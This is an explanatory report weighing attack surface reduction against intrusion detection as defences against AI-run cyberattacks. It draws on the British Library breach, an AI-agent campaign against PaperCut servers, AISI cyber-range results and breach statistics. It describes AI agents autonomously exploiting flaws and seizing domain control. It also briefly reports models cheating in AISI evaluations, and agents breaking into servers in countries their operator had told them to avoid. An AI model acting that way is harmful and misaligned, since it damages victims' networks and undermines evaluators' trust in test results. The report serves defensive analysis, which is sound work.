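# Reducing the attack surface versus detecting intruders: which defence holds up better against AI-run attacks

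## How a network intrusion unfolds and where each defence acts

A network intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, usually to steal data, spy or extort money. Skilled people used to do nearly all of this work, but AI agents can now do much of it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action based on the results of the last. Agents can find exposed systems, write code that exploits their flaws and move through a network with little human labour. Defenders can reduce what intruders can reach, or they can detect and stop them faster. Few organisations can afford to do both fully, so it matters which defence holds up better as attacks become faster and cheaper.

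Attack surface reduction means leaving an intruder less to reach. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The definition applies to a single element of a system as well as to the whole, so it also includes points on inner boundaries, which an intruder already inside can reach and try to misuse.

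### One intrusion from start to finish

In October 2023 the criminal gang Rhysida attacked the British Library with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment. People carried out the intrusion using ordinary methods, and the Library later published a timeline with clock times, which is rare. The stage names used here come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Version 20, the current one according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 15 "tactics" for corporate networks. MITRE defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for performing an action, such as getting into the network or stealing passwords.

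An intruder starts with reconnaissance, which means finding a system it can reach. In the 2023 attack on the British Library, that system was probably a terminal server, which let outside contractors and the Library's own administrators work remotely. The Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) places the first detected unauthorised access there, at 23:29 on 25 October.

Intruders usually first get in by logging in with a stolen password or by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. The Library's advisers think the gang more likely used a stolen login, but it destroyed too much evidence for them to be certain. The terminal server did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password. The Library had introduced that check for its cloud applications in 2020 but left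 out its on-site servers for practical and cost reasons, and it thinks this gap probably contributed to the attack. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, is more definite in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), which attributes the attack's escalation to the missing check on an administrator account.

The other way in is through a software flaw, as in a 2024 intrusion at a US federal agency. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes the case in *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement*. A flaw in a publicly reachable server program became known on 30 June, and intruders used it to enter the victim's network on 11 July. Had they attacked before the program's maker released a fix, the flaw would have been a zero-day. Researchers measure time to exploit, the interval between the release of a fix and the first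 known attack on any victim, which is negative when the attack comes first. Sometimes no single flaw is enough, and the attacker needs an exploit chain, which uses several weaknesses one after another to get what none of them gives alone.

Once inside, an intruder looks for credentials, meaning passwords and other proofs of identity, that give it wider access. In a typical corporate Windows network, the main target is a domain administrator account, which controls all the machines and users. Better credentials help the intruder spread from the first compromised machine to others, which is called lateral movement. The time between first access and the move to a second machine is the breakout time. The Library's first evidence of movement around its network dates from 23:32, three minutes after the first sign of entry. Its old and complicated network layout then gave the gang wider access than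 a modern design would have allowed.

At 01:30 on 28 October, about 50 hours after the first sign of entry, the gang transferred 440GB of data out of the Library. It took about 600GB in all. It also encrypted systems and destroyed servers. Staff recognised a major incident only at 07:35 that morning, when a member of the technology team could not get onto the network.

### Where the defences sit

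Attack surface reduction includes three kinds of measure: concealment, closure and hardening. Concealment makes a service reply only to users who have already proved their identity. Closure removes the service or takes it off the internet. Both act before an intruder first gains access. Hardening makes a reachable system harder to misuse through patching, safer settings, fewer privileges and segmentation, which divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. At least one hardening measure applies at each stage of an intrusion.

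Detection can begin only after the intruder does something visible. Much of it now relies on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that watches for malicious behaviour and can block it.

| Stage | What reduces the attack surface | What a defender might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a reachable system | Concealment, closure | Probing in the web logs |
| First access | Patches, multi-factor authentication | A login at an odd hour, a malicious file |
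| Stealing credentials | Fewer privileges, fewer stored passwords | Runs of failed logins |
| Lateral movement | Segmentation | Unusual connections between machines |
| Reaching the goal | Encrypted data, limits on outgoing traffic | Large transfers, mass encryption of files |

The right-hand column lists few ways to detect intruders in the early stages. At the US agency, the intruders' probing left traces in the web logs, but CISA's investigators read them only after the damage was done. The useful signals come later in an intrusion, when defenders have less time to stop it.

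### The race that detection has to win

Detection therefore works only on a condition, and the security writer Winn Schwartau put it into a formula in 1999. In an article for Cyber Defense Magazine, Schwartau explains it with a jeweller's shop. The window breaks at one blow, so it gives no protection time. The alarm registers the break in a second and the police need two minutes, which leaves the robbers 121 seconds. Stronger glass changes the outcome only if it holds for longer than that. In general the defender is safe when

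P > D + R

where P is the time the protections cost the attacker, D the time to detect and R the time to react. For a network, P is the intruder's time from first access to its goal.

At the Library, P was about 50 hours. The monitoring system blocked suspicious activity after 52 minutes and alerted the security manager 54 minutes after that, so D took up a small part of the available time, but the reaction failed. The manager extended the block, scanned for vulnerabilities and watched the logs. Colleagues looked further in the morning, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account the same day. The missing step was containment, which means cutting an intruder off by isolating machines, ending sessions or revoking credentials. The gang came back, though it is not known whether it used the same account.

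At the US agency, an EDR alert appeared on 15 July, four days after the intruders got in, but nobody saw it. Nine days later the intruders broke into a second server through the same flaw. One of the servers they used had no endpoint protection. Staff noticed further alerts on 31 July and contained the intrusion the next day. The dwell time, the interval between first access and discovery, was about three weeks. This compares with a global median of 14 days in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the firm's own investigations.

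Both victims had working alarms, but hours or days passed while people assessed the alerts or overlooked them. Defenders could sometimes survive such delays when intruders were slow. Schwartau's example of a well-equipped network detects an attack in ten seconds and needs nine minutes to react. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average breakout time of criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. A nine-minute reaction would be fast enough for the average intrusion but far too slow for the fastest. CrowdStrike sells EDR software and has an interest in making speed look urgent, but detection vendors also acknowledge that speed limits what their own products can do. In *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, Bianco writes for the detection vendor Splunk that an alert an hour after the event is too late if the whole attack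 takes minutes.

Surface reduction doesn't depend on a fast response during the intrusion. An intruder can't use a service that has been removed, however fast they work. Patching does have a deadline, because the fix has to be in place before the attacker arrives. The US agency had not yet patched the first server when the intruders arrived, 11 days after the flaw became public. When they got into the second server, the agency was still within the official patching window.

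Surface reduction is limited by how many attack routes it covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that every step on a route must succeed, but one complete route is enough. Removing a step blocks every route that runs through it and leaves the others open. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, exploits were the most common way in, at 32%. Perfect patching would not have stopped the initial entry in the other two thirds, and the Library's attackers probably also got in without an exploit.

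### How an agent differs from a script or a worm

A script carries out a fixed list of steps and stops when one of them fails. Classic worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, were scripts of this kind. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, relied on vulnerabilities its makers had chosen in advance, so patching them stopped it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this fixed approach "encoded logic" and contrast it with the "generated logic" of an agent, which examines each target, makes a plan for it and revises the plan when it fails.

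Researchers tested an experimental worm driven by a language model on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or measuring attack and defence. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The researchers had planted common vulnerabilities throughout the network, so these figures are a poor guide to how much of a real company's network would fall. They do show that one program, without human direction, can get into many machines by different routes.

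This changes the odds for both defences. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that a thousand copies of an ordinary worm typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they all try the same thing. A thousand agents that each try something different have a thousand separate chances to succeed. Closing one hole used to be enough to stop a worm, but it removes only one of an agent's options.

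### Two meanings of "outpaces"

Asking which defence outpaces AI-run attacks can mean asking which one prevents more harm for the same money today, or which one's advantage grows as attackers get faster. "Harm" also needs a careful definition. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) notes that people have measured the contest between attackers and defenders by expense, damage and inconvenience, and he doubts that a single balance is worth defining.

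Lohn's 2026 model shows how the level and the trend can differ. He distinguishes a blockade, in which at least one defence must hold, from a delay strategy, in which each defence only has to slow the attacker long enough for somebody to notice. In one of his examples, a blocking defence fails 43% of the time. The chance that an attacker gets past a delaying defence undetected is e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of detection and τ is how long the defence delays the attacker. This chance is 37% when λτ is 1, another of his illustrative values. With these numbers, an attempt is about five times less likely to get through ten delaying defences than through ten blocking defences bought for the same money.

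If attackers work twice as fast while detection stays the same, the chance of slipping past one delaying defence rises to 61%. A blocking defence still fails 43% of the time, so ten delaying defences become about thirty times more likely to fail than ten blocking defences. Faster attackers can also make more attempts, which raises the risk under either strategy. If detection doubles its speed too, λτ does not change and the delaying defences keep their lead on each attempt. These numbers are only illustrative, but any defence that relies on catching the attacker depends on relative speed. Lohn is unsure how far AI will change the relative speed of attack and detection. Phishing still depends on a person clicking, AI does not make disks encrypt faster, and defenders can deliberately slow things down by requiring approvals or throttling transfers.

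The trend need not favour surface reduction, either. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who divides spending between discovery and response. At the lowest attack cost examined, the best plan puts all the extra money into response. Compared with a plan that can adjust only discovery, this plan cuts expected compromise time from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's own units. The model considers cheaper attacks, while the calculation above considers faster ones, and the two changes may require different remedies.

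The amount a defender has already spent matters too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give the example of a border wall. A wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go through the gap. Surface reduction is somewhat similar. The Library's multi-factor authentication covered its cloud applications but not the terminal server.

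### Why the defences overlap

Hardly anyone buys only one kind of defence, and several measures belong to both kinds. Segmentation, the clearest example, removes some of an intruder's routes and slows the intruder down on the rest, which lengthens P and gives detection more time. Bianco recommends it for when detection is too slow. The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Network Security Strategy for AI-Accelerated Attacks* (2026) recommends it as a way to reduce the attack surface further, after mapping, closing and patching whatever attackers can reach from the internet. EDR is a detection tool that can also prevent attacks. At the Library, newer protective software recognised and stopped the encryption attack on laptops and desktops, but older software on the servers could not.

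Lohn models the combination with 100,000 attackers who learn from each failure, facing 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at every attempt. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is just under 5%. Doubling any one of the number of defences, the attempts each takes or the detection rate lowers that chance to around one in a hundred million. The result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the defences fail independently, when a single stolen administrator login may open several at once. The second is that defenders who discover an attacker remove it and repair everything it broke, whereas the British Library discovered its intruder within two hours and unblocked the account the same day.

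## How fast AI-run intrusions have moved

At the end of August 2026 an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI agents to exploit two newly announced flaws in print-management software. Within 49 hours the agents had broken into at least 440 servers. GreyNoise, a security company that runs a worldwide network of sensors to attract and record attacks, published a to-the-second timeline of the campaign. Another firm found the attacker's working files. The two accounts show which parts of an AI-run attack are fast and which are not.

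### The PaperCut campaign by the clock

The software, PaperCut, lets schools, offices and libraries track printing and charge for it. Many customers run it on their own servers. On Windows it runs with the highest system privileges by default, and the server is usually part of the organisation's central Windows network. So an intruder who takes over the server is well placed to move further into the network.

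On 27 August, PaperCut published an advisory and emergency fixes for two flaws that, chained together, let an outsider without a login run code on the server. According to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026), someone was already exploiting the flaws by then, so they were zero-days for the earliest victims. The attacker in this campaign came later and worked from the fixes.

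At 14:44 UTC on 31 August the attacker created an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and copies of the software from before and after the fix. By 15:54 the agents had compared the two versions and were developing exploits. At 16:09 a scanning tool found 462 servers that looked vulnerable, and by 16:26 the list of possible targets had grown to 1,005 addresses. The attacker then built a small private imitation of a victim's network, with eight invented users, to practise on. At 18:39, 3 hours and 55 minutes after starting, the exploit worked on a real server in Australia. By 21:00 the attacker had domain administrator access there.

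The full campaign began at 08:30 the next morning, with hundreds of agents running a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex and working in parallel. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and began collecting credentials within a minute. After an hour they had reached 78 organisations and become domain administrator at eight of them. GreyNoise recorded the last break-in at 15:45 on 2 September. The whole project had taken about as long as the Rhysida gang's attack on the British Library took from the first sign of entry to the copying of data.

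The attacker already had a working exploit and a sorted list of targets, so the figure of 11 organisations in 26 seconds mostly reflects the number of sessions opened at once. The pace soon dropped to a little over one organisation a minute for the other 67 breached in the first hour. From then until the day's last break-in, at 23:12, the agents breached roughly ten more servers an hour.

For a single victim, the time between the break-in and full control of the network matters more. GreyNoise reports that the agents took between five and 144 minutes in the cases where they became domain administrator. At a high school in the United States, they took seven minutes. The nine-minute reaction in Schwartau's example would have been too slow for that school but fast enough for the slowest case. GreyNoise also mentions delays of several days at some victims because the attacker did nothing, so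 the range seems to leave out idle time. CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes covers only the move to a second machine, so it can't be compared directly. Still, the agents' times at single victims don't look far outside what criminals had already achieved, and the number of victims they attacked at once stands out more.

### Why 440 break-ins led to 12 takeovers

Most of the intrusions stopped well short of full control:

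| Stage reached | Number | Share of all 440 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut server compromised | 440 | 100% | – |
| Credentials harvested | 280 | 64% | 64% |
| System or domain secrets taken | 147 | 33% | 53% |
| Domain administrator | 12 | 2.7% | 8% |

GreyNoise concludes that traditional hardening helps, but the table is weak evidence that the victims' defences caused the steep last drop. GreyNoise's one explicit example of a defence that worked is a web application firewall run by Cloudflare, a filter that inspects requests before they reach a server. It defeated an attempt at 17:01 on 1 September. Because it kept the agents out altogether, it can't explain why they stalled on servers they had already entered.

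Part of the explanation is that the attacker did not follow up promptly on every victim. Eight of the twelve takeovers were among the 78 organisations broken into in the first hour, a rate of about one in ten. The other four were among the remaining 362 break-ins, or about one in ninety. This pattern would be expected if the attacker kept collecting new servers and neglected old ones, although the first targets may also have been easier. The count of twelve may be slightly too low, because GreyNoise's timeline places the first takeover in Australia but its breakdown by country lists none there.

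Blackpoint, a firm that monitors its clients' networks, stopped an attack on one PaperCut server and traced it to a directory the attacker had left open to the internet. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes one of the attacker's files, from 1 September, which lists 291 failed targets by cause. In 161 cases the exploit reached its trigger but the expected output never appeared. Another 60 servers ran the attacker's code but did not create the intended administrator account, 56 did not accept a changed setting, 12 timed out, and two had other problems.

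The 60 servers that ran the code are the most informative group. Windows denied access on 19 of them, and limited privileges may well have been the reason. At least 17 could not reach the expected Windows domain. Seven were not Windows machines, so a Windows command would have failed there regardless of the owner's security. The attacker had already run code on all 60, so even a "failure" in its records was a serious breach for the victim. Blackpoint also found that endpoint protection had blocked some of the attacker's programs. The project recorded the obstacle and changed its approach in later versions.

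The twelve takeovers are better evidence for hardening than the many intrusions that stalled. GreyNoise found that the agents gained domain administrator access in three ways. Some print servers held the credentials of privileged users. Some networks had not patched two Windows flaws from 2021. On others, PaperCut was running on the machine that controls the domain, or under a domain administrator's account, so the agents had little left to do. The owners could have removed all of these old weaknesses beforehand, without having to react in seven minutes.

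The counts also do not measure the final damage. Blackpoint found that on 3 September the project still had 398 candidates with Windows domains on its active list, 367 of them marked as failed or incomplete. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to pass the access on to others or use it for theft or ransomware. The 280 victims whose credentials the agents harvested remained at risk after the agents stopped, because a stolen password works until somebody changes it. Schools and other educational bodies made up 204 of the 440 victims and seven of the twelve takeovers, which GreyNoise attributes mainly to who buys PaperCut.

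### An agent that chose its own targets

The PaperCut attacker picked the product and supplied an exploit that needed no login. A few months earlier, another attacker left more of the choice to the agent and got much poorer results. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, recovered the log of a session from 7 May 2026 in which a Chinese-speaking operator gave a task to an agent running a DeepSeek model. Unit 42 found no human instructions after the first.

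The agent began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It located 84 installations and found one running a vulnerable version, but the exploit required at least one of two settings and the target had neither. The agent judged Langflow not worth more effort and compared ten other product families by the number of exposed installations. After looking for published exploits, it chose n8n, which automates office workflows. More than 25,000 n8n installations were visible in China alone. The agent sampled about 100, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The n8n exploit needed a web form open to anyone, but the forms the agent found required a login. The agent then scanned more than 50 other systems without finding a usable form. The recovered session ends there, with no successful break-in.

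*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from UT Austin's security centre (RSOC), credits ordinary configuration hygiene with keeping the agent out. Unit 42 stresses that the agent narrowly failed, since weaker settings would have let it in. The details support both readings. The three n8n systems were still unpatched when the agent attacked, but a login requirement protected at least one of them.

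The same operator did better by hand, extracting data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems at others. Unit 42 counts more than 460 attempted targets across manual and autonomous work, which puts the confirmed success rate at about 3%. The true figure is uncertain because the operator deleted at least one target list. Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting analysis in minutes. That seems high for a search through public listings and about 40 version checks, but the agent clearly did the work without supervision.

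The agent also exposed the operation when the operator asked for a file server. It started one in the operator's home directory, which made the access keys, exploit scripts, target lists and session logs public. The PaperCut attacker's files were open to the internet too. Much of what is publicly known about how these two attackers worked comes from such mistakes, and more careful groups would leave less to find.

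### Longer attacks in the laboratory

Field cases rarely show how far an agent could have gone if its operator had persisted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this on cyber ranges. Its main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

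Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported three complete runs out of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version of the same model had completed six. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The April version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office-computing sections and never reached the industrial part.

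Models whose weights anyone can download have followed. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete runs, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Closed | 22 | 3 |
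| Claude Mythos Preview, May | Closed | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 |

By the summer of 2026, four closed models had finished the range, and the best of them did so in seven of ten attempts. The leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average.

Compounding across steps helps explain why the number of complete runs can rise so abruptly. If each of the 32 steps has the same independent chance p of success and the model cannot retry, it finishes with probability p³². Finishing three runs in ten requires a p of about 96.3%, and finishing six in ten requires about 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of complete attacks. Hardening that lowered p from 98.4% to 95% would cut the completion rate from 60% to about 19%. Real agents do retry, so hardening would probably achieve less than this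 unless something also limits the number of attempts.

The ranges provide little information about speed in hours, because AISI plots progress against tokens, the units of text a model processes. It allows up to 100 million tokens per run, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI also has a separate suite of shorter tasks, which it measures by the time a human expert would take, not the time the model takes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends and solved nearly all the longest tasks in the suite, so AISI had no tasks long enough to find their limit.

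Later models are more capable. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on the CyScenarioBench benchmark, against 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

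However, attackers do not need the best model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did not get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for cyber work. GreyNoise doesn't say which DeepSeek model the PaperCut attacker used. If it was similar in ability to V4-Pro, breaking into hundreds of organisations took much less skill than finishing The Last Ones. That is plausible, because the PaperCut agents repeated a short, prepared attack on many networks, whereas The Last Ones requires a long chain of successful steps in one.

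The Last Ones doesn't test how these models would do against somebody trying to stop them. It has no defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring, endpoint detection and live incident response, but none of the post titles on its blog up to 26 October announced results from one. A July report on the blog said that models cheated in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to treat exact success counts with care.

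The consultancy Booz Allen has tested whether AI models can get from first access to domain administrator on a defended Windows network. Only Claude Mythos did, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen scored the models from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, so the successful attack left traces for a defender to find, though a defender might not have acted on them in time.

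### Worms were faster

Guan and colleagues built an adaptive worm and timed its spread in a laboratory, in hours and days. Each run began with one agent on one machine, with no information about the network. The agent used an open model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. Its copies made further copies, reaching five generations on average and seven at most, and shared any passwords they found. Only 44% of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, but other copies could try again later.

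The worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days, or about one every eight hours. It spread steadily at first, then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. A worm on a real network might spread more slowly, because the test network had planted vulnerabilities and no endpoint detection or active firewall. The language model also ran on a shared pool of processors that a real worm would have had to steal.

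This is very slow by the standards of older worms. That is the central comparison in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) by Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry in 2017, who objects to security vendors presenting "machine speed" as something AI has brought about. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. At that rate one infected machine becomes 440 in about 75 seconds, whereas the PaperCut agents needed 31 hours from the launch of the full campaign.

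Hutchins adds that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. He writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to reply to "hello". He also argues that most criminals have little reason to adopt AI, because they can already buy polished criminal software as a service.

Hutchins's argument about speed is sound, but his claim about adoption is weaker. flyingpenguin's reply, *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, accepts the basic defences he recommends, such as segmentation and changing credentials, but objects that the adoption claim rests on private experience nobody can check, and that he accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times while rejecting the same company's figure for AI-enabled attacks. As a counterexample, it cites session logs, published by the research group OALABS, of an amateur who used commercial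 AI tools to breach at least 14 companies. Hutchins published on 3 September, the day after the last PaperCut break-in that GreyNoise recorded and six days before Blackpoint released its findings.

The comparison with worms also leaves out preparation, which AI shortened much more than it shortened the spread. Slammer and WannaCry spread quickly because their makers had planned the attacks in advance. The fix for the flaw WannaCry used had been out for months, which gave its makers time to prepare. The PaperCut attacker went from an empty workspace to a real victim in an afternoon, four days after the fix came out.

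Blackpoint reaches a similar conclusion from the attacker's files, where it found no new exploit technique. Ordinary scripts did much of the repetitive work and could handle 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. Between runs, the AI did the work that normally takes up an engineer's day: it worked out why attempts had failed, changed the code, chose which targets to try again and left notes for the next session. For instance, when several servers answered only over encrypted connections, the AI changed the project's shared code, and the next pass completed the attack on eight more systems.

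People were still involved in the operation. GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority" of tasks ran autonomously, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint says the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation. Both can be true, since an operator can hand over nearly every task and still make the most important decisions. The logs include a request for permission to continue and a long scan that the user interrupted. The attacker also gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but they still broke into 20 servers in those countries.

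Neither firm measured how many hours of work the agents saved. The saving was large enough for the attacker to keep more than 500 targets in progress at once, but not to follow up promptly on every server the agents had gained access to.

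## What dwell time and time to exploit measure

PaperCut and the other documented AI campaigns are single cases, whereas companies that investigate breaches publish annual statistics covering many more intrusions. People cite four of these measures to argue that detection is improving or that attackers are outrunning it, and each measures a different interval:

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier figure | 2025 |
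|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time (median) | First access | Discovery | 11 days (2024) | 14 days |
| Hand-off time (median) | First access | A second criminal group has access | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |
| Breakout time (mean) | First access | Move to a second machine | 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes |
| Time to exploit (mean) | Release of a fix | First known attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days |

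The breakout figures come from CrowdStrike and cover only criminal intrusions. The other three sets of figures come from Mandiant and its parent company, Google. Mandiant bases *M-Trends 2026* on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

### Which intrusions count towards dwell time

Mandiant calculates median dwell time from the targeted attacks it investigated in a calendar year. If endpoint software blocks an intruder in the first minute, the targeted company has little reason to hire Mandiant, so the median omits the fastest detections. It also omits intruders nobody has discovered. Nor does it reflect the successes of attack surface reduction, because when an attacker finds no way in, there is no intrusion to investigate.

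Median dwell time can be very different among another firm's clients. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days across 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Of the victims, 84% employed fewer than 1,000 people, and 69% of the cases came from customers whose networks Sophos already monitored. The median was two days for those customers and five for organisations that called Sophos in. Sophos sells monitoring, and the gap doesn't measure the benefit of monitoring alone, because its customers may differ from other victims in other ways. According to SecurityBrief UK, Sophos' overall median fell from four days to two a year earlier because the company added monitored customers to the data.

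The start of an intrusion can also be uncertain. Mandiant found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network appliances, lasted 393 days on average. These appliances usually can't run EDR, and many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators often can't establish how the intruder got in. Sophos found that some firewalls kept logs for only seven days, or even 24 hours, by default. When the early evidence is gone, investigators may date the first access too late and underestimate the dwell time.

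### How the median can rise while detection improves

Suppose an investigator handles 100 intrusions a year, some by criminals whom victims find quickly and some by spies whom they find slowly. In year one, victims find 70 intruders after 8 days and 30 after 130. In year two they find both kinds sooner, but there are more spies:

| | Found quickly | Found slowly | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
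| Year one | 70 after 8 days | 30 after 130 days | 8 days | 44.6 days |
| Year two | 45 after 4 days | 55 after 120 days | 120 days | 67.8 days |
| Year two with year one's mix | 70 after 4 days | 30 after 120 days | 4 days | 38.8 days |

The median rises fifteenfold because the middle case is now an espionage intrusion, and the mean also rises, but by less. The improvement is visible when the mix of cases is held constant, as in the last row.

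Something similar probably happened in Mandiant's data. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the increase from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Both categories had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups grew from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Those percentages are shares of groups, not intrusions, so they can't be used to adjust the median as in the table.

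Victims got slightly better at finding intruders themselves in 2025. They were the first to notice in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Their median time to notice fell from 10 days in 2024 (Kutscher, 2025, *M-Trends 2025*) to about nine days in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

The trend is less clear for intrusions that victims learned about from someone else. Help Net Security reports a median dwell time of 25 days for these cases in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, but Kutscher gives 26 days for 2024. The 11-day figure may combine warnings from outsiders with ransom notes, which arrive sooner. The median more than doubled if the 25-day figure also combines them, but barely changed if it covers only warnings from outsiders.

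### When the attacker ends the count

In 14% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. In 2024 the median dwell time was five days in such cases and ten days when victims found the intrusion themselves. Judged by dwell time, a ransom note on day five therefore looks better than an alert on day ten, even though the defender who received the note detected nothing.

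Leaving aside warnings from outsiders, the relation is

recorded dwell time = min(D, A)

where D is the time the defender would need to detect the intruder, as in Schwartau's formula, and A is the time until the attacker announces itself. Suppose D is nine days and A is five, which gives a recorded dwell time of five days. If AI helps the attacker finish in one day, the recorded figure falls to one day, but the defender is no faster than before. The effect on Mandiant's overall median is limited, because ransomware made up only 13% of its 2025 investigations. It could be much larger for a firm that mainly handles extortion.

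Dwell time also ends at discovery, so it leaves out R, the time needed to react. In September 2026 attackers broke into a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run non-profit, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine hours to contain it. Judged by its dwell time of 19 minutes, DIVD's defence would look excellent, yet the attack remained uncontained for more than a day after detection.

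### What a negative time to exploit means

The published time to exploit is an average over vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The mean fell from five days in 2023 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. Flaws that nobody exploits don't enter the average, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from a newly announced flaw.

The dates of first exploitation are imprecise. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 analysis, explains that victims and software makers often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter. It adds that better detection of zero-days may account for part of the trend, since finding early attacks that investigators would once have missed lowers the average even if attackers behave as before. The mean is also a poor guide to a typical flaw, because attackers used 70% of the 138 vulnerabilities in the 2023 sample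 before a fix existed, but the published average was positive.

Time to exploit counts each flaw once, however many victims it has. The PaperCut flaws have a negative time to exploit because the first attacks came before the fixes, but the AI agents broke in four to six days after the fixes were released. A company that had installed the fixes promptly would have been safe from the agents, though not from the earliest attacks.

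Sophos instead measures the interval for each victim, and finds a median of 322 days between the maker's fix or advisory and the attack. It could identify the flaw in only 52 cases, and more than two thirds of those involved one flaw in SonicWall firewalls, so the median depends heavily on a single product. Even so, at least half of these victims were attacked more than ten months after a fix or warning. Sophos's 322 days and Mandiant's −7 are compatible, because the first attack on a flaw can come before the fix while most of its victims are attacked long afterwards.

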